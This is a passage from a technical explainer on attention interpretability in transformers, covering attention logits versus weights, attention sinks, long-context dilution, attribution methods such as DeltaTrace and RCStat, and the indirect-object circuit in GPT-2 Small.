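Attention weights share a denominator, so a position can lose weight even when its own match with the query hasn't changed. The table shows two ways the weight on "Anna" can fall while its logit stays at 2.

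| Change | Anna | thanked | her | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logits 2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – |
| Raise the logit of "her" to 2 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | – |
| Add a sink with a logit of 6 instead | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.973 |

Anna's logit alone doesn't show the change in its weight, but someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the head was now scoring "Anna" lower. In all three rows, "Anna" has about 2.7 times the weight of "thanked", because its logit is still one higher.

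The derivative of the softmax describes this competition for small changes:

∂Aₛ/∂zⱼ = Aₛ (1 − Aₛ) if j = s, and −Aₛ Aⱼ otherwise

Anna's attention weight increases at a rate of 0.22 as its own logit rises. It decreases at a rate of 0.16 as the logit for "thanked" rises, and 0.06 as the logit for "her" rises. These rates sum to zero, as shift invariance requires. Franco and colleagues use such derivatives in ACC++ to estimate how much each signal from an earlier component affects an attention weight. They add up each signal's effect along a path on which all the logits grow from zero to their actual values. In the example, the path would start with equal weights, so the estimates would account for the rise in Anna's weight from 0.33 to 0.67. A signal gets credit only if it raises Anna's logit by more than the attention-weighted average increase across all the logits, so a signal that raises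 them all equally gets none.

*WISH* (2026), a method for choosing which heads to use in explaining vision-language models, carries the calculation through to an output logit. Let Gⱼ be the rate at which the output logit rises with the weight on position j, and let Ḡ be the average of these rates, weighted by attention. Raising the attention logit of position j then changes the output logit at the rate

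Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)

For "warmly", the rate is 0.5 for "Anna" and the average is 1.22, so raising the attention logit for "Anna" changes the output logit at a rate of 0.67 × (0.5 − 1.22) = −0.48. This fits the earlier result that blocking "Anna" raises the head's total.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks like the one in the table are common in real models. An attention sink is a position, usually the special token at the start of the text, that receives a large weight whatever the text is about. According to a widely discussed explanation, set out in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a query's attention weights must sum to one even when no key is relevant, so the model learns to put the surplus weight on a position where it does no harm.

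Ran-Milo (2026) proved part of this explanation for a specific task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Each sequence in the task begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the token vectors so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else, it must output zero. Ran-Milo proved that as a single softmax attention layer approaches perfect performance, its weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

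The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some ordinary tokens kept a fixed share of the weight at a position where the output should be zero. The value matrix would then have to map those tokens almost to zero. But the model uses the same matrix to compute the average at the trigger, which must preserve those tokens' content. The average excludes the start token, so that token's value can be zero without creating this conflict. In models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

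Ran-Milo also showed that the sum-to-one rule causes the sinks. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of positions, so its weights can all be zero at once. It can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. When he trained both kinds of model, only the softmax models developed strong sinks.

This theoretical argument uses weights, although theory habitually uses logits. It requires that the weights sum to at least some fixed amount and that adding a key never increases an existing weight, and neither fact can be seen from a single logit. Weights are the natural choice for studying what normalisation forces a model to do.

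Ran-Milo's task is artificial, but he cites two heads that behave in much the same way. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. One in Llama 2 7B attends to varied positions in computer code but concentrates on the first position in Wikipedia text. For heads like these, the largest weight on the heat map often appears when the head is doing nothing.

Analysts sometimes drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one. In the last row of the table, this would restore the original 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which fairly represent how the head weights the words relative to one another. But it would hide that the words now receive only about a thirty-seventh of their original weight.

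### Dilution in long texts

Ordinary positions can also use up attention if there are enough of them. Suppose that every logit lies between −a and a, and that the head attends over L positions. One position gets the most weight it can when its own logit is a and all the others are −a:

A_max = exp(a) / (exp(a) + (L − 1) exp(−a)) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) exp(−2a))

With a = 5, the limit is about 0.96 for 1,000 positions and 0.02 for 1,000,000. The best match has the same logit in both cases, and so does each weaker match, but a million weaker matches together outweigh the best one.

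Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*. If the logits lie between −a and a, and the normalisation rule doesn't depend on the text's length L, every weight lies between C₁/L and C₂/L, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. They conclude that the weights inevitably become uniformly small as the text grows. This is true in the limit, but for the softmax C₂ can be as large as exp(2a), which is about 22,000 when a = 5. In that case, the upper bound rules nothing out until the text is longer than about 22,000 tokens.

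Mudarisov and colleagues tested GPT-2 on at most 1,024 tokens of *War and Peace*, so their experiments address a different aspect of the problem. They compared the tokens with the highest weights against randomly chosen ones by measuring the distance between each group's combined vector and the rest of the text. Once the highest-weight group exceeded about 6% of the text, it was statistically indistinguishable from the random group. An attention head in GPT-2 thus seems able to single out only a small part of its input, even in short texts.

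To escape dilution, the gap between the best logit and the others has to grow with the length. For one position to keep half the weight against equal rivals, the gap must be ln(L − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 positions and 13.8 for 1,000,000. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for several relevant positions. If R of them lead the rest by a margin Δ, their combined share is

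R / (R + exp(−Δ)(L − R))

The share falls towards zero if Δ stays fixed, and a margin that grows like ln L can preserve it.

Some models now build this growth in. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests SSMax, which multiplies every logit by s ln N, where N is the amount of material the model searches and s is a tuned constant. Suppose N is the number of positions, L, and one position's logit exceeds each of the others by g. SSMax widens that gap to s·g·ln L, so the ratio of the other positions' combined weight to its own is (L − 1) / L^(sg). When sg is greater than 1, this ratio shrinks as the text gets longer. The drawback, which Mudarisov and colleagues note for any sharper softmax, is that small differences between close logits cause large swings in the weights, which makes training less stable.

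*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports how much a similar logarithmic scaling of the queries helped one model with full attention. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three tests: finding one fact, finding the right fact among several similar ones, and following a chain of variable assignments.

| Test | Queries scaled? | 16K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
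|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | No | 99 | 75 | 1 |
| One fact | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Similar facts | No | 92 | 4 | 0 |
| Similar facts | Yes | 98 | 97 | 83 |
| Variables | No | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Variables | Yes | 19 | 18 | 21 |

Multiplying a query by a positive number doesn't change the order of its logits, so the recovery suggests that the model's queries and keys still matched reasonably well at 64K but the correct match was getting too little weight. Scaling did little for variable tracking at 16K, so dilution was probably not the main problem there.

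Researchers usually measure dilution in the weights. *DashAttention* (2026) describes it using the entropy of the weights, which grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, as it would if the head spread its attention evenly. Limiting a head to its k highest-scoring positions caps the entropy at log k. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says that sinks and dilution make each other worse. A sink that takes half the attention halves every other weight at any length, but the loss matters more when those weights were already tiny. The paper treats removing sinks and recovering useful information as separate claims that need separate measurements, because a model could do the first without the second.

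Dilution also makes weights harder to compare between texts of different lengths. A weight of 0.01 is half the average in a text of 50 tokens, but a hundred times the average in a text of 10,000 tokens. Weights from different heads can be compared on the same text, but across texts of different lengths it is often better to compare the difference between two logits.

### Calculating on both sides of the softmax

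Theorists often do part of a calculation in logits and the rest in weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies how much training data a single head needs before it learns to copy the previous token. Copying the previous token is the first step in induction, the mechanism that let Haiku repeat "Aunt Sally".

The theory starts with a Bayesian prior, which describes how likely each set of parameters is before training. Gaussian parameters lead to a Gaussian distribution over the logits, so it is easy to write down how unlikely any pattern of logits is. Two numbers describe the patterns that matter in this task: an amount added to the logit at every position, and an extra amount added for the previous token. Softmax is shift-invariant, so the first number doesn't affect the attention weights and can be dropped.

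That leaves the gap between the previous token's logit and the others. If w is the weight on the previous token and the remaining positions share the rest equally, the mapping Lavie and colleagues derived is equivalent to

gap = ln((L − 1) w / (1 − w))

With 25 positions, equal attention gives each position a weight of 0.04 and a logit gap of 0. A weight of 0.5 requires a gap of 3.2, and a weight of 0.9 requires a gap of 5.4.

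The prior penalises the square of the gap, while the fit to the training data depends on w, because the weights determine what the head copies. The sum of the two has two minima, one for nearly uniform attention and one for copying. More data deepens the second, and at about 300 training sequences it becomes the lower of the two, so the best solution jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying. Networks trained in the ordinary way showed the same abrupt change. In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the copying pattern emerged gradually.

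The theory also predicts that the amount of data needed grows roughly as L ln² L. The squared logarithm comes from the penalty on the gap, because the gap has to grow with ln L for one position to stand out from the others. These results are for one head in one layer, trained directly on copying. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether the jump would still occur in a two-layer model that learns induction as a whole.

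Logits also appeal to theorists because they are computed using a matrix that is the same for every text, whereas a set of attention weights is specific to one text. Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output on a long text often doesn't determine its weights. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, considered the outputs on all possible inputs for stacks of single-head attention layers with no masking, residual connections or MLPs. For almost all choices of parameters, these outputs determine the query-key matrix of every layer, expressed in terms of the original input, and the combined effect of the value matrices. They do not determine the query and key matrices separately, because a change to one can compensate for a change to the other. This supports the usual practice of working with their product, W_QK.

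Recovering these matrices from real measurements would be much harder. If a layer makes all the token vectors identical, the later layers' query-key matrices no longer affect the outputs, so no test of the outputs could identify them. Even when the vectors stay distinct, Konda's proof relies on nearly identical inputs, and each layer roughly cubes the differences between them. Ignoring constant factors, differences of 0.1 would shrink to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. In an ordinary transformer, residual connections carry the original differences forward, so neither the proof nor the problem of shrinking differences transfers directly.

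### DeltaTrace: an exact formula for large changes

The derivative of the softmax, like AttnLRP's softmax rule, is accurate only for small changes. When we raised the logit of "her" from 0 to 2, Anna's weight fell by 0.24. The derivative at the starting point predicts a fall of 0.06 × 2 = 0.12, half the actual fall.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, give a formula with no such error. Write A for the old weights, A′ for the new ones, and Δz for the changes in the logits. First define the logarithmic mean of each position's two weights, a kind of average that always lies between them:

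ℓⱼ = (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) / (ln A′ⱼ − ln Aⱼ)

(If the weight hasn't changed, ℓⱼ is simply that weight.) The change in the weight is then

A′ⱼ − Aⱼ = ℓⱼ (Δzⱼ − m), where m = Σₖ ℓₖ Δzₖ / Σₖ ℓₖ

The formula holds because the logarithm of a weight equals its logit minus a term shared by all the query's weights. The change in the logarithm is therefore Δzⱼ minus the change in the shared term, and multiplying that by ℓⱼ gives the change in the weight. The weights sum to one before and after, so their changes sum to zero, which makes the change in the shared term equal to m.

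In the example, the logarithmic means are 0.535 for "Anna", 0.197 for "thanked" and 0.215 for "her". Only the logit of "her" changes, so m = 0.215 × 2 / 0.946 = 0.454. Anna's weight changes by 0.535 × (0 − 0.454) = −0.243, exactly the fall from 0.665 to 0.422. Positions compete for weight because each one gains weight only if its logit change is greater than the average change, m.

DeltaTrace uses this formula as one step in attributing a language model's response to the words in its context. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen words masked, and measures how much the log-probability of the same response changes. It then works backwards through both runs and divides that change among the masked words. In attention layers, both the weights and the values change between runs, and Liang and colleagues split the joint effect equally between the two. The scores always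 add up to the measured change, but each word's share depends partly on this convention.

The evaluation compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The main test masked the highest-ranked words first and recorded how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, where lower is better, and the next best method scored 0.349. On a task that asked for eight items at once, three of the other methods, including AttnLRP, did better. The test also suits DeltaTrace, because it masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run.

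The same formula applies to the softmax at the end of the model, so DeltaTrace can explain a log-probability. Most of the methods covered earlier stop before that softmax and explain an output logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping there. When the model is very confident, the gradient of the probability almost vanishes, which leaves little to distribute. Any error made at the last step also spreads back through the entire network. DeltaTrace avoids both problems by using logarithms and exact differences, but it requires a second run of the model.

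### RCStat: should observers use logits too?

*RCSTAT* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that observers should use attention logits instead of attention weights, because the softmax exaggerates the dominant tokens and flattens the middle of the range, which discards "subtle yet potentially meaningful contextual signals". Its method, RCStat, uses the logits directly to measure how strongly a model's response draws on its prompt.

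For a given head, let X be the logit between a token in the response and a token in the prompt, and let Y be the logit between two tokens in the response. Mahapatra and colleagues define relative contextualization as

RC = max(X − Y, 0)

A head's score is the average over all such pairs, with X and Y treated as random draws. The score is high if tokens in the prompt often have higher logits than the response's own tokens. Comparing every X with every Y is slow for long responses, so the paper also derives an upper bound that needs only the two sorted lists of logits.

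To find the part of a prompt that supports a passage in the response, RCStat picks the heads with the highest average RC over the whole text. It then scores each part of the prompt by its RC in those heads. Mahapatra and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, with two sets of texts whose correct sources were known. They also selected heads again, using attention weights instead of logits in the formula for RC. The table gives the percentage of passages matched to the right part of the prompt.

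| Heads used | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| Top 20, chosen with logits | 93.9 | 79.4 |
| Top 20, chosen with weights | 90.0 | 71.3 |
| Bottom 20, chosen with logits | 29.5 | 2.8 |
| Bottom 20, chosen with weights | 35.7 | 4.7 |

Choosing 20 heads with logits worked better than using all heads, although the gain on VERI-GRAN was small and that test had only 200 examples. Choosing with weights was slightly worse than using all heads on QuoteSum and clearly worse on VERI-GRAN. Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that logits contain more of the information that separates useful heads from useless ones.

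The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the softmax discards information about the relative sizes of a query's logits. The logarithm of a weight equals the logit up to a constant shared by all of that query's weights. If X and Y come from the same query, that constant cancels in X − Y, so RC would be the same whether calculated from the logarithms of the weights or from the logits.

Switching from logits to weights in the table therefore changes the scale, so that differences among low-weighted positions almost disappear. It also removes the constant for each query. Applying RC to the logarithms of the weights would separate these two effects. If that worked as well as using the logits, the change of scale would explain the difference in the table, and observers could keep their weights and take logarithms. Mahapatra and colleagues do not report this test.

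In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention*, Fasina, Pohle and colleagues (2025) come close to claiming the opposite, that attention is invariant to the softmax. Their proof applies to heads whose attention varies smoothly once the positions are suitably rearranged. It also assumes that the model's loss approaches zero as certain differences within the attention matrix grow without limit. These are strong conditions. Logits and weights still aren't interchangeable in an ordinary head, where an attention sink can cut a word's weight from 0.67 to 0.02 without changing its logit.

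### Pooling logits across queries

RCStat doesn't take X and Y from the same query. It pools the logits of all the queries in the response, so the constants no longer cancel. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each of two queries has one logit for the prompt and one for the response:

| | Prompt (X) | Response (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 3 |

Of the four ways to pair an X with a Y, only X = 3 with Y = 1 gives a positive difference, which is 2, so the average RC is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding 10 to both of Query 1's logits doesn't change its attention weights or the head's output. But the pooled values of X become 13 and 1, and those of Y become 11 and 3. The positive differences are now 2 and 10, so the average RC rises sixfold to 12/4 = 3. If we compared X and Y only within each query, the average would be 1 both before and after the change.

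Such shifts are possible in a real network. If we added the same vector to all of a head's keys, all the logits for a given query would shift by the same amount, though that amount could differ between queries, and the model's output would stay the same for every text. (Llama rotates its keys to mark their positions, so there the vector would have to be added after the rotation.) Two models with identical behaviour and identical attention weights could therefore receive different RC scores. Pooled RC is an unsound measure of what a head contributes, because it depends on shifts in the logits that never reach the rest of the model.

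RC may still be a good predictor. Mahapatra and colleagues also used it to compress a model's cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, by deleting the entries that matter least. Here they did test a version that compares logits within each query, and it did worse than the pooled version. With half the cache of Llama 3.1 8B deleted, the error in the last layer's attention output was 0.104 for the pooled version, 0.162 for the within-query version, and 0.218 for TOVA, an earlier method based on attention weights. At 70% deletion, the errors were 0.284, 0.301 and 0.364, respectively.

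The constants in this model thus seem to correlate with something useful, perhaps because queries with unusually large logits count for more in the pooled average. The correlation may not hold in another model. The within-query version is unaffected by arbitrary shifts and still beat TOVA, but RCStat also lets each head keep a different share of its cache, so this result doesn't prove that logits are better than weights either. Mahapatra and colleagues don't report a within-query version for attribution, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on QuoteSum depends on the constants.

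## Checking attention-based explanations against interventions

We can check explanations based on either attention logits or attention weights by intervening on the model. This is most informative when researchers already know a good deal about the mechanism, because they can compare the explanation with what they know. The standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

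A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the output logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because the model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank some other word first.

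### How GPT-2 Small chooses the name

The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. It begins at the second "John", where two duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John". Two induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", because earlier heads have copied information about "John" there. Both groups write a signal at the second "John" that indicates where the first one was.

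At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this signal forward. The signal enters the queries of three name mover heads and lowers their attention to "John". These heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its output logit. Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its output logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

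### How patching established the roles

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's, measures a head's direct effect on the output together with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. They recorded the model's activations on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the second version and all other heads held at their original outputs. Any change in the logit difference therefore came from the patched head, either directly or through the MLPs.

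Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Patching any of the three name movers lowered the logit difference, and patching either negative name mover raised it. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They multiplied the vector at each name after the first MLP by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, which simulates the head attending fully to that name. For each name mover, the name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the figures were 98% for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head.

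To find out what influences where the name movers attend, the researchers patched earlier heads only where they feed into the name movers' queries. Four heads had noticeably larger effects than the others. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

These S-inhibition heads could be sending the identity of the repeated name, its position, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that altered one kind of information at a time. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

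| Identity signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal made the model prefer "John" on average, while inverting the identity signal only about halved its preference for "Mary". The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When the researchers patched those heads with outputs that carried an altered position signal, the drop in the preference for "Mary" was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

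The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

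### What each kind of explanation recovers

Wang and colleagues found that the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and that the negative name movers attended in the same way. Their heat maps therefore look alike, although the name movers raise the output logit of "Mary" and the negative name movers lower it. Multiplying each head's output by the unembedding weights for "Mary" distinguishes the two groups by sign, which measuring the length of the copied vector would not do because length is never negative.

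The S-inhibition heads are even easier to misread. They make "John" *less* likely, but their attention weight from the last word to the second "John" averaged 0.51, which might suggest that "John" was a candidate answer. The circuit uses the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", although their attention from "John" to "went" looks irrelevant on a heat map. Someone familiar with induction heads might instead expect them to predict "went" again.

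After Wang and colleagues had identified the important heads by patching, attention weights were still useful for forming hypotheses about what each head did. Within a name mover head, the attention weight on a name also correlated strongly (above 0.81) with how far the head's output pointed towards that name. If we already know that a head copies, its attention weights are therefore a good guide to how much it copied.

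Wang and colleagues did not test a frozen-attention attribution such as ALTI-Logit, but the method implies that it would miss how a repeated name changes the attention weights. Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6 and "John" a weight of 0.1, and full attention to either name would add 5 to that name's output logit. The attribution gives the position of "Mary" a contribution of 3.0 to the logit difference and the position of "John" a contribution of −0.5, for a total of 2.5. Suppose also that without the signal from the repeated name, the head would have given each name a weight of 0.35, making the total zero. All of the head's preference for "Mary" then depends on "John" occurring twice, but the attribution counts "John" only as evidence against "Mary".

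| Heads | Attention weights | Attribution with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Show attention to "Mary" | Gives "Mary" positive credit |
| Negative name mover | Show attention to "Mary" | Gives "Mary" negative credit |
| S-inhibition | Show attention to the second "John" | Misses the effect on the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token and induction | Show attention to the first "John" or "went" | Misses the same effect, one step earlier |

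ALTI-Logit's perfect score on this task does not show that it credits the second "John", because the benchmark counts only the earlier mention of the correct name as evidence. AttnLRP could in principle credit the second "John", since it passes relevance back through queries and keys. A QK attribution for the name movers could show which features determine where they attend, but tracing those features back to the repeated name would take further steps.

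### Attention totals in audio-visual models

Researchers have tested how well attention predicts the effects of interventions in newer models. Cascone and colleagues also compared attention with MALT and the other attribution methods on their video-captioning models. For each word that named a sound event or its source, they measured how much attention the model gave to video and audio positions. They then replaced the sound with silence or the video with black frames and recorded which change lowered the word's output logit more.

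On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, attention weights correctly identified whether video or sound mattered more for 85% to 86% of words, depending on how the researchers totalled the weights. Always choosing video would have scored about the same, because removing the video had a larger effect than removing the sound for 464 of the 543 words. Attention was higher on video for nearly every word and identified at most 11% of the cases where sound mattered more. MALT identified 54% of those cases and 97% of the video cases.

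The table gives the average of the success rates on the two groups, on which a constant answer scores 50%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, three versions | 50–55% | 50–52% |
| ALTI-Logit | 71% | 61% |
| AttnLRP | 75% | 74% |
| MALT | 76% | 74% |

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, as one of the attention versions did, was not enough. The methods that did better all measure contributions to a particular output logit. On a third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, these methods did no better than always giving the same answer, scoring between 48% and 51%. Sound mattered more for 223 of 547 words on that model, and the three attribution methods identified only 1% to 6% of those 223.

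### Approximating attention knockout

Attention knockout sets the attention logits of chosen positions to minus infinity, as when we blocked "thanked" in the first example. Doing this separately for every head and every word is slow, so *WISH* estimates the results from derivatives. It takes Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ), the rate from the previous section at which the output logit changes with a position's attention logit, and adds it up over the set R of blocked positions. The estimated fall in the output logit is

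Σⱼ∈R Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ∈R Aⱼ)

The denominator accounts for the softmax, which scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. In "Anna thanked her", the formula gives 0.245 × (4 − 1.22) / 0.755 = 0.90 for blocking "thanked", which matches the fall we found earlier. For blocking "Anna", it gives 0.665 × (0.5 − 1.22) / 0.335 = −1.43, which matches the rise from 1.22 to 2.66 apart from rounding. The formula is exact here because the head's total is linear in its attention weights. In a real model, it is an approximation because of the layer's MLP and normalisation.

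In each of six vision-language models, the median rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was at least 0.999. But both are effects on the word's logit lens score in the same layer, so they don't include any resulting changes in later heads.

A second experiment measured how blocking heads affected the final prediction. For each object word in a caption, the researchers chose heads with WISH and blocked them all from attending to the image. The word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one dataset and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image, or those that attended most to the object itself, had on average no more than 37% of the effect of blocking the heads chosen with WISH.

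The test favours WISH, which selects heads by estimating the effect of knocking them out. But the test still shows that a head can attend strongly to the right object without much influence on the word.

### Human agreement and circuit recovery

Researchers would not need interventions if the explanations that people find convincing were also the faithful ones. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how convincing and how faithful explanations are for classifiers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. Experts had highlighted the words that made a sentence biased, on average fewer than two per sentence.

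They fine-tuned base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, both with standard training and with training that also rewarded last-layer attention to the highlighted words. They then tested three attention-based methods: last-layer attention, rollout, and attention multiplied by its gradient. They measured each method's plausibility as the AUC for ranking the highlighted words above the rest.

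The researchers looked for a circuit by masking the highlighted words and ranking attention heads by how much the prediction changed when each head's original output was restored. They then restored the top 30 heads together and measured the gap between the average predictions for biased and unbiased sentences. Retention is this gap divided by the same gap in the intact model.

| Model | Training | Best AUC of the three methods | Retention with 30 heads |
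|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base | Attention-supervised | 0.566 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | Standard | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large | Attention-supervised | 0.535 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | Standard | 0.687 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | Attention-supervised | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa-large | Standard | 0.620 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | Attention-supervised | 0.661 | 0.03 |

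Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.31, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, and the researchers note the low statistical power.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The highest value, 0.92, comes from a model whose original gap was only 0.0163. Removing the same 30 heads from that model left a gap of 0.0159, so those heads were hardly necessary. Thirty heads are about a fifth of a base model's heads but only 8% of a large model's, which may partly explain RoBERTa-large's low scores. Because the test masks the words the experts chose, it shows how the model carries information about those words, but not whether it relied on others.

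Another result is a reason not to train models to have convincing heat maps. In both BERT models, rewarding attention to the highlighted words lowered the AUC of last-layer attention on new sentences, from 0.523 to 0.476 in the base model and from 0.554 to 0.487 in the large one.

### Backup heads

Interventions can be misleading too. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the rest had more varied attention patterns. The negative name movers also became less negative, and one began to push the output towards "Mary".

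Path patching had already revealed the name movers' direct effect because it holds the other heads fixed. It measures how much the name movers normally contribute, whereas removing them measures how well the model can perform without them. Someone who had only removed them might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

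Inputs can substitute for one another in a similar way, as the video did for the sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The sign of MALT's audio contribution matched the sign of the measured effect of silencing the sound for only 48% of words. When Cascone and colleagues averaged the effects of silencing the sound with the video present and with the video blacked out, the agreement rose to 95%. The poor match came largely from testing the sound only when the video could replace it.

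Redundancy also makes it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the logit differences. These stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or one whole class. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences diverge by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not include. Wang and colleagues also studied only attention heads in detail, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

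### The choice of ablation

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. They instead used the head's average output over prompts with the same grammar but three different names. Every original prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would have kept the signal that one name occurs twice.

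There may be no neutral replacement for inputs. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, replacing the sound with silence raised the output logit of words naming the sound's source by 1.20 on average, while replacing it with quiet white noise lowered the logit by 2.15. Cascone and colleagues conclude that neither is a neutral way to remove audio. Even with a different replacement, MALT's scores were still almost unrelated to the measured effects.

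### Can a better score mean a worse circuit?

Researchers often evaluate a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, achieving 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better on this measure, coming within 0.1, but it leaves out heads that the model uses and failed the completeness tests more easily.

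Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, investigated how often such scores favour the wrong circuit. They took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including indirect object identification, and swapped some components for others to make alternatives of the same size. The standard score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, where smaller is better. They compared it with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For the second measure, they always replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, a method known as resampling.

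The table gives the percentage of pairs of alternative circuits in which the circuit with the better standard score reproduced fewer of the model's answers.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

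No type of replacement was always the worst. When one circuit in the pair was the published indirect object circuit, the score was wrong in 33.9% of cases with averages as replacements, but only 3.9% with zeros. Across four automated methods for finding circuits, the score was also wrong in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components still run, but on inputs they would never receive in the intact model, so a circuit can score well because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had persistently scored higher. The ranking reversed in 96 of them.

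The two measures would probably disagree somewhat even without distortion, because one compares whole distributions and the other compares only answers. Many of the errors under resampling were also minor. For indirect objects, the circuit that the score preferred matched 2.75 percentage points fewer of the model's answers on average, compared with 15 points when the replacements were zeros. The second measure doesn't directly test mechanism either, since it also replaces signals from outside the circuit, and a circuit could give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Patching individual routes, as Wang and colleagues did, is less exposed to this problem because most of the model keeps its normal activations.

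### Cost

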